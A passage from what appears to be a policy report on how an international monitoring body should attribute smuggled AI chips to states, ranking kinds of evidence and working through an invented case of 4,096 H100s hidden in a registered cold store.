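| Diversion, with no state breach shown | An authenticated chip, the sales records, and a rule in force that the movement broke | "Unidentified people diverted 512 servers. The evidence does not show that the exporting state breached the agreement." |
| Failure of due diligence | The diversion, the date from which the state knew or should have known of the risk, and a reasonable measure that it failed to take | "The transit state received a specific warning on 4 March. It could have suspended the distributor's license before the servers left on 12 May, and did not." |
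| Official participation or direction | An identified official, agency or agent, that person's legal link to the state, and an act that concerned these chips and broke a duty | "The host state's industry ministry ordered the purchase of 512 servers and told the buyer to hide them." |
| Breach of a registration duty, whoever was behind it | Chips that inspectors have counted and authenticated, their location on a given date, and the register for that date | "On 20 August the host state had an undeclared cluster of 4,096 H100s on its territory. This finding does not depend on who put it there." |

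A finding of "not shown" is weaker than a finding of "complied". If the exporting state opened its license files and they were in order, the body should say that the state took reasonable measures. If the state never answered, the body should find only "not shown".

Failure of due diligence is the easiest finding to overstate. The International Law Commission remarks that it may be difficult to isolate an omission from the surrounding circumstances. A long description of weak customs, corrupt police and a busy black market can convince a reader that the government is at fault without identifying anything it should have done. The monitoring body can prevent this by specifying, in the sentence that states the finding, which measure the government should have taken and when.

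"Official participation" can refer to anyone from a port clerk to a president. A finding that uses the term should name the highest office the evidence implicates and say that it implicates no one more senior, because readers will otherwise assume the president was involved.

The registration finding is useful only if the treaty text makes clear that a breach doesn't depend on what officials knew.

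### Ranking the evidence

Evidence points to a government when a criminal network working alone would rarely have left it behind. The table ranks eight kinds of evidence by that standard, strongest first. The order is a judgment and assumes the monitoring body has already confirmed that the evidence is authentic.

| Evidence | Innocent or criminal explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Official orders that name the chips or the shipment | An official wrote the order for private gain | Look for the order in the ministry's own file register, and see whether other offices acted on it |
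| Payment from public funds before delivery | The agency thought it was buying lawful stock, or somebody embezzled the money | Compare the price, description and approvals with the agency's usual purchases |
| False official declarations | The official copied a company's lies | Read the file that the official had on the day of signing |
| Military or ministry use | The agency bought from a dealer's stock, or rents time on a private owner's chips | Find out whether the agency planned for these chips before the diversion |
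| A customs waiver for the shipment | An officer took a bribe, or the goods qualified for an ordinary exemption | Find out who asked for the waiver and how many other importers got one |
| Inaction after a specific warning | The warning reached the wrong office, or police were secretly watching the smugglers | Follow the warning from desk to desk, and compare the response to similar warnings |
| Obstruction of inspectors | The site holds military or commercial secrets | Offer an inspection that protects the secrets, and see whether the government accepts |
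| State-arranged power and land | Governments do this for many factories and data centers | Compare the terms with those of other projects, and read what the applicant declared |

Orders are stronger evidence than payments because a buyer may not know how the seller got the goods. The price can show whether the buyer had reason to be suspicious. An H100 cost roughly $31,000 in 2025, so an agency that paid $50,000 per chip, without a warranty, to a company founded that spring had every reason to ask where the chips came from. Payments also have the practical advantage that banks in other countries often hold copies of the records. According to *5G CATS* (2026), investigators reconstructed recent American smuggling cases from shipping and payment records, though only months or years after the chips had moved.

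Military use shows only who ended up with the chips, so it belongs lower on the list, though many people would put it first. A planning document from before the diversion would make it almost as strong as evidence of an order. If an army laboratory reserved rack space for 512 servers of a particular model in February, and smugglers took 512 servers of that model from a warehouse in May, it is hard to believe that the laboratory bought them by chance from a dealer's stock.

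Cheap land and electricity rank last as evidence of government involvement because they are worth little compared with the chips. A site with 4,096 H100s holds about $128 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. If the whole site draws 4.1 megawatts, it uses about 36 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $2.9 million at 8 cents each. Charging half price would save the site $1.4 million a year, around 1 percent of what the chips cost, and mayors offer similar discounts to ordinary businesses such as fish-processing plants.

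Procurement records for the building may be stronger evidence than the subsidy. Baker and colleagues point out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, and that the suppliers' records could reveal hidden sites. If a state construction agency ordered server racks and high-capacity network switches for a building that the land registry lists as a warehouse, somebody in that agency knew what the building was for, and the evidence belongs near the top of the table with the false declarations.

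Some obstruction would itself be a breach. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, parties promise not to deliberately hide activities from one another's satellites and other remote sensors, and mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement. A government that arrested a technician for reporting a site would be in breach even if the site turned out to be legal. A private owner who hides a site's chillers under a false roof does not put the state in breach unless officials helped.

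This ranking applies only to deciding whether a government took part. The best evidence of a failure of due diligence is a specific warning, and an order from a minister is irrelevant to that question.

Several pieces of weak evidence can together point to a government if they trace back to one office. A customs waiver, a fast grid connection and a refused inspection can each have a plausible innocent explanation. But if the same deputy minister's office requested all three within a month, an innocent explanation also has to account for that pattern.

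### Bribes, provinces, state firms and tenants

It is not fully settled whether the rule on officials who exceed their powers also covers officials who take bribes. *State Responsibility for Corruption* reports that there is no significant case law applying the International Law Commission's articles to bribery, and that commentators disagree, though a significant number hold that a corrupt official's act is still the state's. The opposing argument, which comes from disputes between states and foreign investors, is that a company that pays a bribe can hardly believe the official is acting with the state's authority. This may be a good reason to reject the company's claim, but it has much less force against another government that had no part in the bribe and relied on the official's stamp. The monitoring body should therefore probably attribute the act to the state and say in the same sentence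 that the official took money for it.

It is harder to tell a bribed officer from one following orders. Money from the smugglers suggests a bribe, although some officers take bribes for doing what their superiors want anyway. The duty roster can help, because a bribed officer can let crates through only on his own shifts. If uninspected crates went through on six different officers' shifts, the smugglers either bribed all six or had help from someone who could instruct them. A government that later arrests the officer and hands over his bank records has a much better case that it was not involved than one that promotes him.

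A province's purchase is still the state's act, even in a federation whose constitution gives the capital no power over the province, but the finding should name the province. A governor who wanted computers for a technology park is a very different problem from a president who wanted a secret training run, and other states will respond badly if the report doesn't distinguish them. Whether the province's knowledge also counts as the state's is more debatable. The capital may say that it never saw the warning the province received, but this is a poor answer if the province had the power to close the site, because it could have acted on the warning itself.

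*Attribution of Conduct to States in Investment Arbitration* treats the line between commercial activity and public power as a recurrent problem with state-owned firms. In a chip case, the investigator can draw that line by asking whether a private competitor could have done the same thing. A private cloud company could buy servers but couldn't exempt its own crates from inspection. The investigator can then read the firm's board minutes, which may record a ministry's instruction to buy these particular servers.

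Renting can make a government look more or less responsible for a smuggled cluster than it is. Suppose the logs show that a foreign navy used the cluster. It may have rented 5 percent of the chips by the hour from an owner who lied about where they came from. Or it may have leased all of them for five years under a contract signed before the owner had any chips, which is effectively a purchase. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, and rate them as moderately effective but relatively invasive. Such an audit should show who used how much and from what date, and the lease would show what the tenant knew. Two governments can also be responsible for one cluster, because the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once, as the International Law Commission notes.

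Planted evidence is a serious worry for small finds and documents, because a forged memo or a sticker costs almost nothing. Nobody is likely to spend $128 million, build a cooling plant and run it for months just to frame a country. The cryptographic keys inside the chips guard against swapped stickers. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend checking the credentials of everyone who shows inspectors around, because one of the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The best protection against a forged document is a second copy in an archive that the person who supplied the first could not have reached.

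### 4,096 chips in a cold store

In this invented case, three states have been parties to the agreement for a year. A manufacturer in the exporting state sells 512 servers, each with eight H100s, to a distributor in the transit state. Both governments notify the monitoring body, which approves two deliveries of 256 servers each, on 10 February and 2 April. On 20 August, inspectors enter a building in the host state that its owner has registered as a cold store. All 512 servers are inside and running, and cryptographic checks on a sample of the chips confirm their identities.

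At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw about 2.9 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 kilowatt per H100 for a whole facility, which gives 4.1 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart give 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which works out to 5.3 megawatts for these chips.

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their rated speed. On those assumptions, this cluster would pass 10^22 operations, the level at which their draft requires monitoring, in 41 minutes. It would reach the prohibited 10^24 in about 2.9 days, less than the five days the draft allows a government to answer a first inquiry.

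A government could overlook such a place. The site is well below the roughly 10,000 chips that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate, and below the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten write that large cooling towers pay off only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site like this probably has air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. The owner's cover story is also plausible, because a building full of refrigeration equipment draws steady power day and night, much as a data center does.

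The host government can look for chips in ways that a foreign satellite can't. Scher and colleagues expect states to use mandatory reports, sales records and inspections to register even clusters of 1,000 H100s within ten days of the agreement taking effect. But that timetable is for chips already in the country at the start. An owner who smuggles in servers later will not report them, so the monitoring body can't assume that any official knew about them.

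The carrier's records show that all 512 servers left the distributor's warehouse on 12 May without the notice and approval required for a transfer. The transit state's register still listed them there on 29 June. That entry was false, so the transit state has breached its registration duty, though perhaps only because its officials believed the distributor. The host state has breached its guarantee because the cluster was on its territory and undeclared. There is so far no evidence against the exporting state, which gave notice of an approved sale to a lawful buyer.

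The body should make no finding yet about prohibited training. If the cluster ran continuously between 12 May and 20 August, it could have finished about 35 training runs at the limit, but this shows only that prohibited training was possible. To establish whether it happened, inspectors would need the job logs, the stored models or the engineers who ran the jobs.

On 4 March the monitoring body had warned the exporting and transit states that sixteen servers from an earlier order by the same distributor had turned up, unregistered, in a fourth country. The transit state's trade ministry stamped and filed the letter. It had the power to suspend the distributor's license but did nothing in the ten weeks before the servers in this case left. This is a failure of due diligence, which the body can establish without knowing who transported the servers.

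The exporting state had the same letter when it let the second delivery go ahead on 2 April, but it can show that one of its officers visited the warehouse on 25 March, counted the first 256 servers, and had the staff power up a sample to check the chips' identities. Everything was there. A physical check within three weeks was a reasonable response to a warning of that size, although one could argue that the state should have held back the second delivery until somebody had explained the sixteen missing servers. The body should say that the response was reasonable instead of writing only that it found no breach.

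The host state was warned later, when a technician who had repaired the chillers told the national AI office on 3 July that the cold store was full of servers. Nobody from the office visited, so in August the technician went to the monitoring body instead. A site of this size is most likely to be discovered through a person's report, and Scher and Thiergart rate informants, leaks and interviews as a highly feasible way to look for secret data centers.

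The office says that it had two inspectors and sixty reports. That might be a good excuse, so the body asks for the inspectors' diaries. In those seven weeks they visited eleven sites, and nine of the reports behind those visits gave no street address and mentioned fewer than 50 chips. The office had passed over its most specific report, which concerned what may have been its largest case. The host state has failed in its due diligence, but only from July. There is no evidence that the government knew anything in May, when the servers arrived.

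Twelve trucks brought the servers across the host state's border on five nights, and nobody opened a crate. A deputy director of customs had signed a waiver for "refrigeration equipment". He was on duty all five nights, and his bank records show that he received $200,000 from the distributor's broker.

All of this fits a bribe. If the customs official knew what was in the crates, the body can add a finding of official participation, limited to one official who acted for money. The host state will object that his corrupt act was not an act of the state, and it has an arguable case under current law. A careful report would set out both positions and note that the other findings do not depend on which is right.

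The company that owns the cold store has annual revenue of $3 million but paid about $150 million for the servers. According to a bank in a fifth country, the host state's development fund transferred the money on 20 March, before the second delivery had reached the distributor.

The fund does finance several cold stores, as it says, so it could be a victim of fraud. However, this loan was for $150 million, and the fund's next largest loan for a cold store was $6 million. The body should ask who approved the loan before it makes a finding.

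Then the exporting state's intelligence service hands over a memo, dated 11 March, in which the host state's industry ministry orders the fund to pay for 512 servers and to describe the project as a cold store. This is the strongest kind of evidence in the ranking, but it comes from a government that wants the host state punished. The ministry calls the memo a forgery and refuses to open its file register.

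The copy of the memo in the foreign bank's archive settles the matter. Before the bank released such a large sum in March, its compliance department asked the fund what the payment was for, and the fund sent the copy in reply. It had been in the archive for five months when inspectors opened the building. A forger would have had to plant it there before anyone outside the scheme knew that the site existed.

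The body can now find that the host state's industry ministry ordered and financed an undeclared cluster and told the fund to disguise it. But it can't yet find that the ministry directed the smuggling out of the transit state. The memo doesn't mention the distributor, the trucks or the route, and the ministry may have left those to the broker. That matters little here, because this agreement also prohibits states from acquiring undeclared chips.

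A ministry that controlled the whole operation should not have needed a broker to bribe the customs service. Perhaps the ministry hid the operation from customs, or perhaps the broker found a bribe quicker than asking for help. Either way, the bribe is some evidence that the rest of the government was not involved, and the report should include it.

The memo also creates a problem for the exporting state, which supplied it. If that state's intelligence service already had the memo on 2 April, the government let 256 servers go while holding evidence of where they were headed, and its visit to the warehouse looks like a formality. The service says it obtained the memo in July. The monitoring body cannot confirm that, so it should record the question as open.

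| After this evidence | Exporting state | Transit state | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and inspection | No breach shown | Registration breach | Registration breach |
| Warnings | Took reasonable measures | Also a failure of due diligence, from March | Also a failure of due diligence, from July |
| Customs waiver | No change | No change | Also participation by one customs official, if he knew about the servers |
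| Payment and memo | No breach shown, with the date it obtained the memo in doubt | No change | Also direction of the purchase by the industry ministry |

If the body had found at the fourth step that the $150 million came from a private AI company abroad that wanted unmonitored chips, the host state would still have to answer for an undeclared cluster, an ignored warning and a corrupt customs official. But the body would have no reason to say that the host government wanted the cluster. It would turn to the company's home state and ask what that government knew about the company's plans.

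The body may also have to narrow its findings when new evidence appears. If a clerk at the bank later admitted that somebody had paid him to backdate the memo and put it in the archive in September, the body would have to withdraw its finding against the ministry and ask again how the fund came to lend so much for a cold store. The findings on the false register entry, the ten weeks of inaction in the transit state and the technician's unanswered report would stand, because none of them depended on the memo.
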